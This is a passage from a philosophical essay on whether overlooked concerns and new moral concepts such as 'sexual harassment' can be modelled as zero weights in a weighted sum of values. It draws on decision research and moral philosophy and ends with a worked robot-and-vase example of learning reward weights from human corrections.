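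Someone who defends the fixed ratios could reply that her old feature was really pasture with contented animals on it, rather than pasture alone, and that she still values that combination as much as before, relative to output. The rule then holds, but we can apply it only after deciding how to describe her old features in her new terms.

A similar dispute concerns probabilities. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a problem for the general version of reverse Bayesianism that Richard Bradley endorses, and argues that no plausible restriction would give the right results. She thinks we must consider the attitudes people are disposed to have towards propositions of which they are unaware. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers that awareness grows in two stages, in which a person first revises which possibilities she is aware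 of and only then extends her beliefs to them. He argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can define a rule like reverse Bayesianism for the second.

Roussos's division also suits the pasture example, where the difficult question was how to translate the old feature. Mahtani's proposal is harder to transfer. If we say that hens' suffering already had a positive weight for the farm-chooser because she was disposed to care about hens as soon as anyone mentioned them, we make her old values depend on how somebody would have told her. She might have reacted differently to a photograph than to a table of figures.

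de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the orthodox Bayesian view and describes growing awareness as an increase in a person's capacity to discern possibilities. On this view, the farm-chooser's old ranking applied to coarser options, each of which covered many ways for hens to live, much as "coffee with milk" covers both a latte and a flat white for someone who can't tell them apart.

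Pettigrew says in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* that epistemologists have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory account of how to respond to new possibilities. Since the rules for probabilities are unsettled, we shouldn't conclude that a person has made a mistake just because the proportions between her old weights change when she acquires a new concern.

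### Tests that make people aware

One objection is that nobody could find out whether the farm-chooser had been unaware of suffering or indifferent to it. To test her, we would have to describe two farms that differ only in how much the hens suffer, and the description would make her aware of suffering. Li makes this point about bets on unforeseen events, and Schipper concedes that an experimenter may destroy the unawareness he wants to measure.

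Schipper thinks the experiment may still leave a trace in the farm-chooser's choices. Suppose she first sees only output figures and prefers farm A to farm B, by 10 to 7. We then offer her farm C, which has an output of 4 and no suffering, with a brochure about how its hens live. The brochure makes her think about hens for the first time, and she starts to value output minus suffering. She now prefers B to C, by 5 to 4, and C to A, by 4 to 2. Together with her first choice, these preferences form a cycle. But if we offer her A and B again, she chooses B, so the cycle doesn't recur. A person whose preferences were simply inconsistent might repeat it.

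For beliefs, Schipper treats a circle of this kind as a sign that the person had been unaware of something, although an observer couldn't tell what it was. The circle is weaker evidence of unawareness when it involves values, because the same brochure might have persuaded someone who had considered the hens years earlier and dismissed them, and her choices would have made the same circle.

We therefore need evidence from before the test, such as letters she wrote ten years ago, because the test ends her unawareness but doesn't change that evidence. We could check whether she had ever mentioned the hens, rejected an argument about them or paid for information about how they lived. Psychologists can get some of this evidence by asking people to list their own objectives before showing them any others. None of this evidence is conclusive, since people also leave out things they have considered.

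### Expecting to have missed something

So far the unaware person has had no idea that she was missing anything. Li notes that this is separate from the unawareness itself. Insurers in the 1970s were unaware that lead-based paint was harmful, but they could have suspected that they were unaware of something.

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, model such suspicions by adding a consequence called x, or "none of the above". In their example, a patient can take either of two medicines, and each may succeed, fail or have some long-term effect that nobody can yet describe. This gives nine states, of which four are fully describable and five contain x. The patient assigns a probability to discovering something new and a utility to x, which is high if the unknown excites her and low if it frightens her. Discoveries can lower the probability a person assigns to further surprises,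 as when explorers left fewer regions of the Earth unknown, or raise it, as when the structure of DNA opened up new questions.

A person can have similar suspicions about her values. She may accept that people in the past overlooked things that mattered and expect that she is overlooking something too. Expecting this differs from giving a known feature zero weight, and it can affect what she does. Li observes that someone who expects her awareness to grow will want to keep her options open, because her later choices will be better informed. The farm-chooser might pay a little extra to lease farm A instead of buying it, in case she comes to care about something she has not yet thought of. If she were sure that her list of concerns was complete, she would not have this reason to pay more.

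But she can't use the suspicion to choose between farms. Karni and Vierø let a bet pay x only in states where somebody makes a discovery, since otherwise nobody could settle the bet. Known consequences keep their old utilities, whereas an overlooked concern can apply to known outcomes too. The hens on farm A were suffering throughout the ten years she chose it, so what she later learned to care about was already present in the options she thought she knew. If she adds a term for "whatever I have overlooked" to her sum, every farm has some level of it, but she doesn't know which has more.

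## Whether people give weight to concerns they had left out

Suppose we ask the farm-chooser to list everything that matters to her in a farm, and she writes only "output". An analyst who builds her weighted sum from this list in effect gives the hens' suffering a weight of zero. He assumes that people leave a concern off such a list because it doesn't matter to them.

### Objectives that people left off their lists

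Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested this assumption in *Generating Objectives* by asking business students about decisions they had recently made or were about to make. Each student first wrote down every objective relevant to the decision. The students then received a master list of about 30 objectives, ticked the ones that were relevant to them, and marked which of these matched something they had already written. An omitted objective is one that a student ticked but hadn't written down. The table gives the averages for the three studies.

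| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Choosing an MBA programme | Choosing an MBA programme | Choosing a summer internship |
| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Of these, omitted at first | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Share omitted | 56% | 54% | 53% |

Lack of effort probably doesn't explain these omissions. If it did, the students who wrote the shortest lists should have ticked the most omitted objectives, but the first study found no such pattern. The students in the third study were looking for internships and had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through.

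The students also matched the two lists generously. One student matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to "helps me make good networking contacts". A stricter count would have found more omissions.

But an omitted objective isn't always a missing term in the weighted sum, because the researchers chose not to separate means from ends. A student who writes only "a good job after graduation" may later tick networking contacts, a respected company and a better résumé, though she wants these only for the sake of the job.

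The researchers also describe how Keeney, from 1995, helped Seagate Software, a company assembled from about a dozen smaller ones, to work out its objectives. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and sent them their lists to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, of which the average executive had mentioned 14, or 36 per cent. The managers agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the company wanted. This case is weaker evidence about individual values, because an executive can accept an objective for the company without caring much about it, and the study gives no ratings of how much each executive cared.

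### How much the omitted objectives mattered

In the third study, the students rated the importance of each objective from 1 to 9 about five days after ticking it. They gave the omitted objectives an average of 6.8 and the ones they had thought of themselves 7.4. In the second study, the students ranked their ten most important objectives after a week. The omitted objectives had an average rank of 5.8, compared with 5.1 for the others. Both differences were statistically reliable but small.

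The difference was larger among the most important objectives. In the first study, students had omitted 56 per cent of the relevant objectives, so if importance were unrelated to omission, the average student's top five would have included about 2.8 omitted objectives, but it included only 1.4. Although 71 per cent of students had omitted at least one of their top five, only 10 per cent had omitted the most important one.

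In the second study, these figures rose to 35 and 79 per cent, perhaps because after a week the students were less sure which objectives had been their own. People are evidently more likely to think of an objective if it matters a lot to them, but they still miss many important ones.

Judging by the students' own ratings, an analyst would be wrong to give every objective they omitted a weight of zero. He might also get the other weights wrong, which Bond and colleagues call omitted variable bias. Suppose a student prefers famous companies partly because they pay well, but forgets to list pay. If the analyst estimates her weights from her choices, he will attribute some of the effect of pay to fame.

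We can't read the ratings as weights, however, because a weight depends on the range of the options, and the students rated "compensates me well" without knowing how much pay would vary. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) reports experiments in which people who knew an attribute's range still adjusted their weights less than the theory requires when it changed. Ratings of 6.8 and 7.4 are therefore good evidence that the weights aren't zero, but poor evidence that they are nearly equal.

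The researchers also did not test whether the omissions affected anyone's decision. A student might forget to write down that she wants to be near her family and still turn down every distant internship. A weight of zero would then misdescribe both her choices and her values. If she accepted a distant internship because she hadn't thought about her family, a weight of zero would describe how she chose, but not how much she cares about being near them when she thinks of it.

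### Prompts that lengthen the list

In a follow-up study, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney asked students why they had left out objectives for choosing a poster. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49 per cent said in effect that they had thought too narrowly and 36 per cent that they hadn't thought hard enough. Only 5 per cent thought it unnecessary to list objectives at all. But the question called them objectives the students had "missed", which did little to encourage the answer that these objectives didn't matter.

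The researchers also sorted the objectives from their earlier studies into themes and found that the objectives people left out tended to fall within the same themes. In the first study, students thought of an average of 2.60 objectives in the theme they covered best and 0.58 in the one they covered worst. The researchers calculated that these figures would have been 1.84 and 1.36 if theme had made no difference. Part of this gap would arise by chance, because they chose each student's best and worst themes using the same counts they then compared. Still, the pattern fits the students' explanation that they had thought too narrowly.

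In the largest experiment, 295 MBA students listed their objectives for an internship and then received one of six prompts to add more.

| Prompt | Average number added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything you missed | 0.55 | 20.0% |
| People usually list less than half; add any more | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| The same, but add at least three | 3.08 | 86.5% |
| The same, but add at least six | 3.90 | 94.0% |
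| The same, but add at least nine | 4.87 | 86.7% |
| The same, with four categories to consider | 3.56 | 81.4% |

Four out of five students who only reviewed their lists added nothing, so a list may be incomplete even after its author has checked it. Across all six groups, the students rated the added objectives 7.23 on average and the original ones 7.28. However, the researchers had told everyone except the first group that the objectives people leave out are "just as important to them" as the ones they list, which may have led some students to rate their additions highly.

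A smaller experiment avoided this problem. Twenty doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. The researchers then gave them categories such as "personal objectives after graduating", without mentioning the importance of what they had missed, and the students added an average of 4.5 more. A week later, the 16 students who had added objectives rated their additions 7.3 and their original objectives 7.7 on average.

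Some prompts don't help people think of more objectives. In an experiment with 158 MBA students, some received four examples, including "school reputation" and "school ranking". On average, these students left out 10.8 of the objectives they later ticked, compared with 7.9 for students who had no help. The examples may have kept the first group's attention on a few kinds of objective.

### How the description changes the weight

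The way an analyst describes a concern can also affect how much weight people give it. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the attributes of three objectives, which were divided into three to six attributes in total. People gave significantly more weight to the parts spelled out in more detail. This happened with several weighting methods, though somewhat less with those that derived the weights from judgements of whole options.

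Suppose the farm-chooser divides 100 points between output and suffering, and gives suffering 40. If the analyst replaces "suffering" with "injury", "crowding" and "fear", the farm-chooser might give those three a total of 55 points. Her weight on suffering would seem to have risen, although she has learned nothing about hens and the three parts cover the same suffering.

People make a similar mistake about probabilities. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a car that won't start, with branches such as the ignition and the fuel system, and a last branch for all other problems. People estimated how often each branch would be the cause. When the researchers removed some branches, people should have counted those failures under "all other problems". But people, even garage mechanics,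 were insensitive to what was missing. They also judged a branch more important when the researchers presented it as two.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, again found that people moved too little probability to the last branch. They tested several explanations and concluded that availability, the tendency to judge by the causes that come to mind, was an important one. Some people were also unsure which branch a given cause belonged to.

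A weighted sum could also have a last term for everything else that matters. These results suggest that a person looking at a short list of her concerns would give this term too little weight. But we can't check weights the way we check probabilities. We can count how often cars fail to start because of the ignition and see which estimate was closer. When someone gives suffering 40 points under one description and 55 under another, we have no such count, and perhaps she had no definite weight before the analyst asked.

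### Whether the master list creates the weight

A critic could say that omitted objectives had no weight until people saw them listed. According to the theory of constructed preferences, people often work out what they want only when somebody asks them. A student who reads "gives me pride from landing a prestigious internship" might like the idea, tick it, and rate it 7 a few days later, partly because she remembers ticking it, even if prestige had no weight for her before she saw the list. Bond and colleagues allow that people may recall their objectives or construct them from more general knowledge.

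In the 2008 internship study, the researchers added an objective that wasn't on the master list, "allows me to mentor other employees", and the students rated it only 2.9 out of 9. They gave 4.7 to "helps me improve my communication skills", which was on the list but which only five of them had ticked. So students didn't rate an objective highly just because they had read it. But these results don't rule out the critic's claim that students come to value the objectives that appeal to them, because most students had ticked neither of these two.

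The doctoral students are a harder case for the critic, because they wrote their additions before they saw any master list. He would have to say they created the weight themselves while thinking about the categories. This is possible, but the same explanation would apply to the objectives they had listed without help, which they rated only slightly higher than the additions.

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would again need evidence from before the test. One of the internship objectives was to be in a specific location, such as near family or friends. Researchers could first collect records of where students had applied to study and work in earlier years. They could then include location on the master list for a random half of the students. Some weeks later, all the students would choose between real internships, with each location stated.

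If location was already guiding the students' choices, both halves should choose alike. If it mattered to some students but they had forgotten to consider it, the list should mainly affect those who had stayed close to home in the past. If the list creates the concern, it should affect the other students about as much. Random assignment alone can't distinguish a reminder from a new concern, because both would lead students to choose internships closer to home.

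The earlier records would be imperfect evidence, since a student may have stayed close to home to save on rent. There would also be intermediate cases, such as a student who has always valued time with her family but never connected it with internships until she saw the list. In one sense she constructs the objective on the spot, but she doesn't need a new dimension of value, because we can compute her new preference from the time each internship would let her spend with her family. If a student instead starts to want prestige for its own sake because the list made it sound attractive, her earlier values might not imply her new preference.

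### Familiar objectives and missing concepts

Participants in these studies knew what pay, prestige and location were, and the researchers deliberately chose decisions that participants understood well. Forgetting a familiar objective for a few minutes, or even a week, is different from being unaware of it in the economists' strict sense. For example, the internship list included being at a company that sponsors work visas. A student who needed a visa could have overlooked this objective and then recognised it immediately on the list. If she had never heard of work visas, somebody would have had to explain them before she could say whether the objective mattered to her.

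The studies are therefore most informative about someone choosing a farm who knows that hens can suffer but doesn't think of it when she lists her objectives. We shouldn't assume that she gives their suffering no weight. The studies are much less informative about people who lacked the concept needed to recognise the concern on a list.

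## New moral concepts and what could be valued before them

Some moral concepts are so recent that we can ask what people valued before they had them. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, the philosopher Matthew Congdon's examples include "genocide", which he dates to 1942, "sexual harassment", from 1975, and "hate speech", from the 1980s. It isn't obvious that someone in 1970 who had no concept of sexual harassment could have given it any weight, even zero.

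### Carmita Wood's "personal" reasons

Carmita Wood worked in a physics department at Cornell University, where a professor repeatedly made unwanted sexual advances to her. She left the job and applied for unemployment benefits. According to BroadAgenda, a site published by the University of Canberra, the form had a space for her reasons for leaving, and when officials pressed her, she said they were personal. They turned down her claim.

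In 1975 Wood went to a former colleague, Lin Farley, who had a feminist discussion group. Every woman in the group had experienced something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting about it and needed a name for the experience to put on the advertisements. Mac's *Descriptions, Articulations, and the Development of New Moral Concepts* reports that the alternatives included "sexual intimidation" and "sexual exploitation on the job". The women preferred "sexual harassment" because it covered "a whole range of subtle and unsubtle persistent behaviors".

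Miranda Fricker made the case famous among philosophers in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). She calls it "hermeneutical injustice", which occurs when a gap in a society's shared concepts puts someone at an unfair disadvantage in making sense of her own experience. For Fricker, the gap is an injustice and not just bad luck because it results from the exclusion of a group, here women, from the process by which a society forms its concepts. Critics have objected that she overlooks earlier work by women of colour against workplace harassment. Mac also warns against exaggerating how little the victims understood.

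Wood gave up her wages to get away from the professor, so an analyst who estimated her weights from her choices would need a large negative weight on something about the job. A weight of zero better describes how the benefits office treated her reasons. Her case shows that a person can lack a concept and still care a great deal about what it will later cover.

### What the older descriptions could cover

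People in 1970 could describe much of what happened to Wood. The table shows why none of the obvious descriptions covers the same cases as the new concept.

| Description | What it wrongly includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual advances | Welcome ones | Degrading remarks that are not advances |
| Embarrassment at work | A clumsy compliment | Victims who are angry or afraid, but not embarrassed |
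| Losing a job | Redundancy | Victims who can't afford to leave |
| A superior's abuse of power | Unpaid overtime | Harassment by colleagues of the same rank |
| Unwanted kisses | Perhaps nothing | Every other kind of harassment |

But people could also combine these descriptions. Suppose a man at work asks a woman out and she refuses. He may or may not persist, and he may or may not be the one who decides whether she keeps her job. She values the four possible situations as follows.

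| | No power over her job | Power over her job |
|---|---|---|
| He stops | 0 | 0 |
| He persists | −2 | −10 |

As with pleasure taken in cruelty, we can't get these values by weighting the two features separately. We need a third feature, persistence by a man with power over the woman's job, worth −8 on top of the −2 for persistence. Anyone who understood persistence and power could have considered this combination in 1970 and decided that it didn't matter. A zero weight on the combination would have accurately described that person's values.

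The actual concept is harder to assemble because Wood's group wanted a name for a wide range of conduct. A person in 1970 could have listed all the acts of this kind that she knew about. But she could not have told from the list alone whether an unfamiliar act belonged on it, and people who have the concept usually can tell.

The concept of genocide looks easier to define using older concepts. Raphael Lemkin, a Polish jurist, coined the word, and the 1948 United Nations convention defines the crime by an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Someone in 1900 would have understood this definition. Suppose she compared two governments that each killed 10,000 people, one at random to frighten the population and the other to eliminate a religious minority. If she understood the difference but thought that only the number of deaths mattered, a zero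 weight on the destruction of groups would describe her view.

A weight of zero wouldn't describe everyone who lacked the word "genocide". In August 1941 Winston Churchill said of German massacres in the Soviet Union, "We are in the presence of a crime without a name." He was already condemning the massacres, and the new word helped people say what kind of crime they were.

### Agreed facts and different concepts

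The zero-weight rewriting fits R. M. Hare's picture of moral thought. In *The Language of Morals*, Hare (1952) divides what may go into a decision into a principle, such as never saying what is false, and a factual statement of what we would be doing if we took a given alternative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, Hare's account assumed that all moral agents share the same world of facts and bring their values to it. On this view, when we call someone "rude", we describe his behaviour and add our own evaluation.

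If "sexual harassment" works like this, the facts covered by its descriptive part already existed in 1970. People could have known those facts and given them no weight, and when their values later changed, only the weight would have changed.

In *The Idea of Perfection*, from The Yale Review, Iris Murdoch rejects a view that she describes as treating good as "a movable label affixed to the world". Her opponents thought that we could be responsible and free only if we attached the label ourselves. A weight is much like this label, since we can move it from one feature to another without changing either feature.

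Murdoch's objection goes back to *Vision and Choice in Morality* (1956), where she argued that people can differ morally in how they see a situation, not only in what they choose once they agree on the facts. Gomes, in *Iris Murdoch*, quotes her remark that we sometimes need "not a renewed attempt to specify the facts, but a fresh vision". He reads her as holding that properties such as kindness and mean-spiritedness are really in the world, and that our concepts can determine which of them we can pick out.

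For example, two colleagues might both see the professor touch Wood's arm and see her step back. One thinks he is being friendly, while the other connects the touch with last week's remark and yesterday's closed door. On Murdoch's view, only the second colleague has seen these incidents as parts of one thing, so she doesn't just disapprove more strongly of something both have seen.

Hare could answer that the first colleague has overlooked a fact, and that once the second points out the connection, they will again disagree only about values. This is a good answer if she can state the connection without relying on the concept of harassment. If she can't, they have no agreed set of facts to which each could attach a weight.

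### Cases with nothing else in common

John McDowell argued in 1981 that such a statement may be impossible. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, sets out his reasoning and the later debate about it. With one premise added at the end, the argument applies to zero weights:

1. Two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way.
2. Even so, the acts that a moral concept covers may have nothing in common, in non-moral terms, that sets them apart from all other acts.
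3. If they don't, a person who has only non-moral terms can't learn to group exactly those acts together and go on to new cases.
4. A person can give a feature zero weight in her own mind only if she can tell which options have it.

So if sexual harassment is a concept of this kind, people who lacked it could not have given the feature zero weight. An analyst could still put a zero in the formula, but that weight would be the analyst's rather than theirs, as it was with the farm-chooser who had never thought about hens.

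Philosophers call such concepts "shapeless". According to Väyrynen, McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against the idea, and even its later defenders have explicitly concluded only that moral concepts may be shapeless for all we know. So the second premise is possible but not established. Rejecting Hare's analysis of words like "rude" may commit us to a stronger conclusion. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that anyone who thinks such concepts can't be reduced to a description plus an evaluation has to accept that they are shapeless.

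Väyrynen's main claim is that shapelessness is not specific to morality. The word "pain", for instance, may apply to creatures whose physical states have no relevant similarity. This matters a lot in debates about the nature of ethics, but it does not weaken the argument about weights. If someone had only a physical vocabulary and no concept of pain, we would have the same doubt about whether she could have given pain a weight of zero.

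### A pattern that people can learn

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith attacked the second premise in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000. They begin with how our moral judgements change as we get more descriptive information. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge that he acted wrongly. Then we learn that he had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we go back to judging that he acted wrongly.

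Their argument against shapelessness starts from how we learn moral concepts. Twenty yes-or-no features combine in more than a million ways, and nobody learns a moral concept by hearing a verdict on each combination. We hear about a limited number of cases and can then judge new ones. Tsu (2012) explains in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* that they infer from this that the cases must have something in common that we have picked up, even if it is very complicated and nobody can state it.

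The common element may be a list of alternatives. Suppose there are only four games. The first and second share a feature F1, the second and third share F2, and the third and fourth share F3. No single feature is common to all four, as Ludwig Wittgenstein thought was true of games. But each has F1 or F2 or F3, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith count this as a pattern. Sexual harassment could have such a pattern, with one clause for threats, another for persistent remarks, and so on.

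Any collection has a pattern if a list of its members counts as one. Four games, for example, all share the property of being the first, second, third or fourth game. Tsu therefore takes the three authors to mean something less trivial, and raises a difficulty he credits to Jay Garfield. If the pattern is simple enough for people to learn, it is strange that nobody has written it down, even for games. If it is extremely complicated, we need to explain how people with limited minds learn it. Tsu concludes that shapelessness remains a serious possibility.

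Garfield's difficulty may not be serious, because people learn a lot that they can't state. Most of us recognise a friend's voice on the telephone without being able to describe how it differs from other voices, though we must be responding to something in the sound. Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right about moral concepts, their argument shows at most that there was a pattern people could learn from suitable examples, not that people in 1970 could have weighed sexual harassment at zero.

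We therefore have to separate three claims about a feature. It may exist, meaning that some acts have it and others don't. It may be detectable, meaning that a person or a method could correctly sort acts by whether they have it. And a particular person may be able to think of it, so that she can ask whether it matters.

If McDowell's first premise is right, two acts that are alike in every descriptive way must also be alike in whether they are harassment. A new concern about harassment then passes our earlier test for a reweighting, provided that the feature set contains every descriptive feature. This gives us something like the existence of an old dimension, but we can infer little from it about what anyone valued in 1970, since nobody had such a feature set in mind.

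Researchers may detect part of a pattern before most people have a concept for it. Mac mentions that Eugene Kanin published an article on male aggression in "dating-courtship relations" in 1957, before feminists coined the term "date rape" in the 1970s. A reader of his article could have considered the conduct and dismissed it, but a student who had heard only that some men were pushy might not have thought of it as one kind of conduct.

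Whether a concept is available depends on who is sorting the examples. A trainee in 1990 could learn what sexual harassment was because other people told her which cases counted. The same kinds of acts happened in 1970, but few people, if any, grouped them under this heading. But the women in Farley's group recognised their own experiences in Wood's story before anyone suggested a name. The concept, or most of it, seems to have been available to them slightly before the word, so we can't use the date of a word to decide when people could first think about the feature.

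### Names that change what they name

The argument so far has assumed that the harassment already existed in full in 1970, whether or not people could think about it. Congdon questions this in *Moral Articulation* (2024). He thinks new moral terms help to form what they describe, rather than only describing something that "already existed, fully formed and intact".

Congdon distinguishes describing from articulating. Both try to be faithful to their object, but articulating also changes it. Calling the sea tempestuous leaves the waves as they are, whereas a man who comes to call his own emotions tempestuous may alter what he feels. One of Congdon's examples comes from E. M. Forster's novel *Maurice*, in which two men struggle to find words for their love and the love develops as they find them.

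Congdon says that genuine experiences of suffering, humiliation and domination existed before 1975 and can justify moral criticism. But he thinks the new concepts that the feminist movement then introduced also reshaped how people understood things like work, sex and the family, and opened up ways of living well that had not existed.

He contrasts this with Michele Moody-Adams's view that concepts such as justice, equality and dignity could always in principle have condemned the subordination of women, but people misinterpreted them or failed to act on them. On her account, a new name helps people discover a wrong that already fully existed.

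The two positions have different consequences for the zero-weight rewriting. If Moody-Adams is right, harassment was a complete feature in 1970, and someone who could think about it could have given it zero weight. But zero would often be the wrong weight, because a man who sincerely valued other people's dignity already gave positive weight to something that harassment violates, but failed to recognise the violation. When he learned better, he applied an old concern correctly, somewhat like the person who finds out that hens can suffer.

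If Congdon is right, there may have been no complete feature to weigh. A weight of zero has to multiply some level of the feature, and an act in 1970 may have had no definite level. A modeller can now assign levels to acts from 1970, but must take the scale from people who already have the new concept.

We say that the professor sexually harassed Wood, even though he did it before the group chose the term. This seems to favour Moody-Adams, but it isn't decisive, because a description can be true of the past without having been available then. The philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out that the Thirty Years' War began in 1618, although nobody could have known that at the time, because most of the war had not happened yet. Congdon could likewise say that some conduct in 1970 was sexual harassment, although nobody could have described it that way then.

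His view is more convincing for love than for sexual harassment. Two people's love depends partly on how they understand it, so new words can plausibly complete it. The professor's conduct and Wood's distress didn't depend on a name in the same way. Their social meaning did change after 1975. A man who persisted after his employer had banned sexual harassment was also knowingly breaking a rule, and a victim could recognise that other women had had the same experience. But a large part of the wrong was there before these changes, and people could have given that part any weight, including zero.

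In a published symposium on the book, in which Congdon took part, Mac objects that Congdon doesn't distinguish between struggling to express an experience when suitable words exist and struggling because nobody has the words. She also thinks that a phrase like "unwanted kisses" falls between description and articulation, since it refers both to what a man did and to how a woman felt about it.

Congdon accepts that there are such mixed cases. He also concedes that concepts new to everyone would not be special if his book were only about how individuals come to express their experiences. They matter to him because they can change what sort of life human beings can live. This concession matters here because the zero-weight rewriting is about an individual's values. If a person can't form a thought herself, it makes little difference to her whether society lacks the concept or she has never learned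 it.

Gehrman argues in *Moral Articulation, Practical Reason, and the Problem of Progress* that new concepts also give people new things to do. Once Forster's lovers understand what they have, each can decide for the first time whether to write a love letter or end the affair. A worker in 1970 could leave, complain to a friend or put up with the professor, but she couldn't file a complaint of sexual harassment. Her old values did not rank that option, so changing the weights on the options she already had would not fully explain how her choices changed.

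Gehrman also doubts that we can tell whether a new concept is an improvement. She points to people who think that marriage is oppressive and that extending it to same-sex couples was a mistake. We could find out whether they are right only after people had entered such marriages, when it would be too late to undo the change. Hopwood raises a related worry in *Moral Articulation, Historicized Ethical Naturalism, and the Good*. Congdon bases moral judgements on what human beings need to flourish, but he also thinks that what it is to be human changes with our concepts. Hopwood argues that we therefore need a standard of goodness beyond the human, such as Murdoch's, to judge whether a change is for the better. Congdon replies that any such standard either has fixed moral content, which his historical approach was meant to avoid, or is too abstract to guide anyone.

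### Blame for a wrong without a name

The difference between a zero weight and a missing concept seems to matter most when we blame people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* gives a common first account of what a wrongdoer must know. On this account, if John presses a button that starts a treadmill and makes Mary fall, he is directly to blame only if he is aware of doing so under a suitable description and aware that it is morally significant. The entry adds that many philosophers reject the first requirement. John might also be to blame for his ignorance.

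A man who lacked the concept of sexual harassment could still meet both requirements. He might know that he was kissing a woman who had asked him to stop, and that people shouldn't do this. The older description is enough to blame him, although it may not capture everything wrong with what he did. For instance, he might not have realised he was helping to keep women out of jobs like hers.

A person can also give a known harm zero weight in different ways. One man knows that a woman's distress matters morally but doesn't care, and he has no excuse. Another has thought about her distress and sincerely believes that it doesn't matter. He is aware of what he is doing to her but not of its moral significance, so on the first account he too fails the second requirement.

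Philosophers disagree about whether this excuses him. Some think that moral ignorance can excuse people just as factual ignorance can, and others think that it never does. A third position is that excuses come in degrees. On this view, the man who considered the distress and dismissed it will usually have a weaker excuse than one who had no way of thinking of it, because he was aware of the relevant consideration and judged it badly.

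Calhoun argues in *Responsibility and reproach* (1989) that when a whole society treats a wrongful practice as normal and hardly anyone criticises it, individuals who take part are not blameworthy, because social acceptance prevents them from seeing that they are doing wrong. The excuse can apply even to people who have a word for the wrong. A man who understood the term "sexual harassment" might still be excused if everyone around him treated harassment as a joke. The excuse doesn't cover someone who could see for himself that he was hurting a person.

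On Fricker's account, people other than the professor may be responsible for the missing concept. He was responsible for what he did to Wood, but he was not the only one who excluded women from shaping society's concepts. He may have lacked the concept too, but only Wood needed it to explain why she had left her job.

Calhoun thinks it can be reasonable to reproach people even when they have an excuse, because reproach makes moral standards public and conveys that they are binding. If a man has considered a woman's distress and dismissed it, to reproach him is to dispute a judgement he has already made, whereas a man who has never had the relevant concept may acquire it by being reproached.

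## Reward functions that leave a feature out

Engineers often write down what an artificial agent should aim for as a weighted sum. They call the sum a reward function, and the agent looks for the behaviour with the highest total. In its linear form, the reward of a state s is

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w1·φ1(s) + w2·φ2(s) + ... + wk·φk(s)

Here φ1(s) to φk(s) are the levels of k features in state s, such as the robot's distance from a person, and w1 to wk are their weights. Designers usually supply the features. They may also supply the weights, or let the agent estimate them from human behaviour, such as demonstrations of the task.

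We can look up which features a robot's reward function contains, whereas we could only guess which ones the farm-chooser's old values contained. If the function is fixed, the robot behaves the same whether a feature is missing or has a weight of zero, just as each farm's total was the same either way. Its behaviour can differ between the two cases only if it learns its weights.

### Two robots and a vase

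Suppose two robots carry parcels across a room. The direct route saves two minutes but passes very close to a vase, and the longer route avoids it. Each minute saved is worth 1, so, ignoring the vase, the direct route scores 2 and the longer one 0. Both robots take the direct route. Their owner stops each of them once and leads it along the longer route.

The first robot has a feature for passing close to the vase. It assigns a probability of 80 per cent to the feature's weight being 0, 10 per cent to −5 and 10 per cent to +5. Because the robot maximises expected reward, it acts on the average weight, which is zero, and rushes past the vase. The second robot has no such feature and also rushes past.

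To learn from the correction, a robot has to assume something about how people choose. Researchers often assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they usually pick the better option and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In one version, if the direct route is worth d more than the longer one, the owner picks the longer route with probability 1/(1 + e^d). The first robot then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying its old probability for each weight by the chance of the correction given that weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

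| Weight on passing close to the vase | Probability before | Chance of the correction | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 10% | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 80% | 12% | 50% |
| +5 | 10% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The estimated weight falls from 0 to about −2.5. The direct route past the vase is now worth 2 − 2.5, or −0.5, so the first robot takes the longer way, but it still takes the direct route in a room without a vase.

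The second robot has nothing to revise. According to its reward function, the direct route was better by 2, and people choose the worse option in such cases 12 per cent of the time. It has to treat the correction as one of these mistakes and will rush past the vase again.

It has another option if it is also unsure how much speed is worth. Suppose both robots start with an 80 per cent probability that a minute is worth 1 and a 20 per cent probability that it is worth nothing. The table shows how their estimates of a minute's value change if the owner repeats the same correction.

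| | Before | After one correction | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with a vase feature | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Robot without one | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.003 |

At first, both robots explain the correction partly by lowering their estimated weight on speed. But if time were worthless and the vase didn't matter, the owner would choose the longer way only half the time, and she has now chosen it five times out of five. The first robot can attribute this to the vase, so its estimated weight on passing close to the vase falls to −4.7 and its estimate for speed partly recovers. The second robot becomes almost certain that time is worthless. It now has hardly any reason to hurry down an empty corridor, although the owner has never objected to its speed, and it still has no reason to avoid the vase.

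### Omission as certainty of a zero weight

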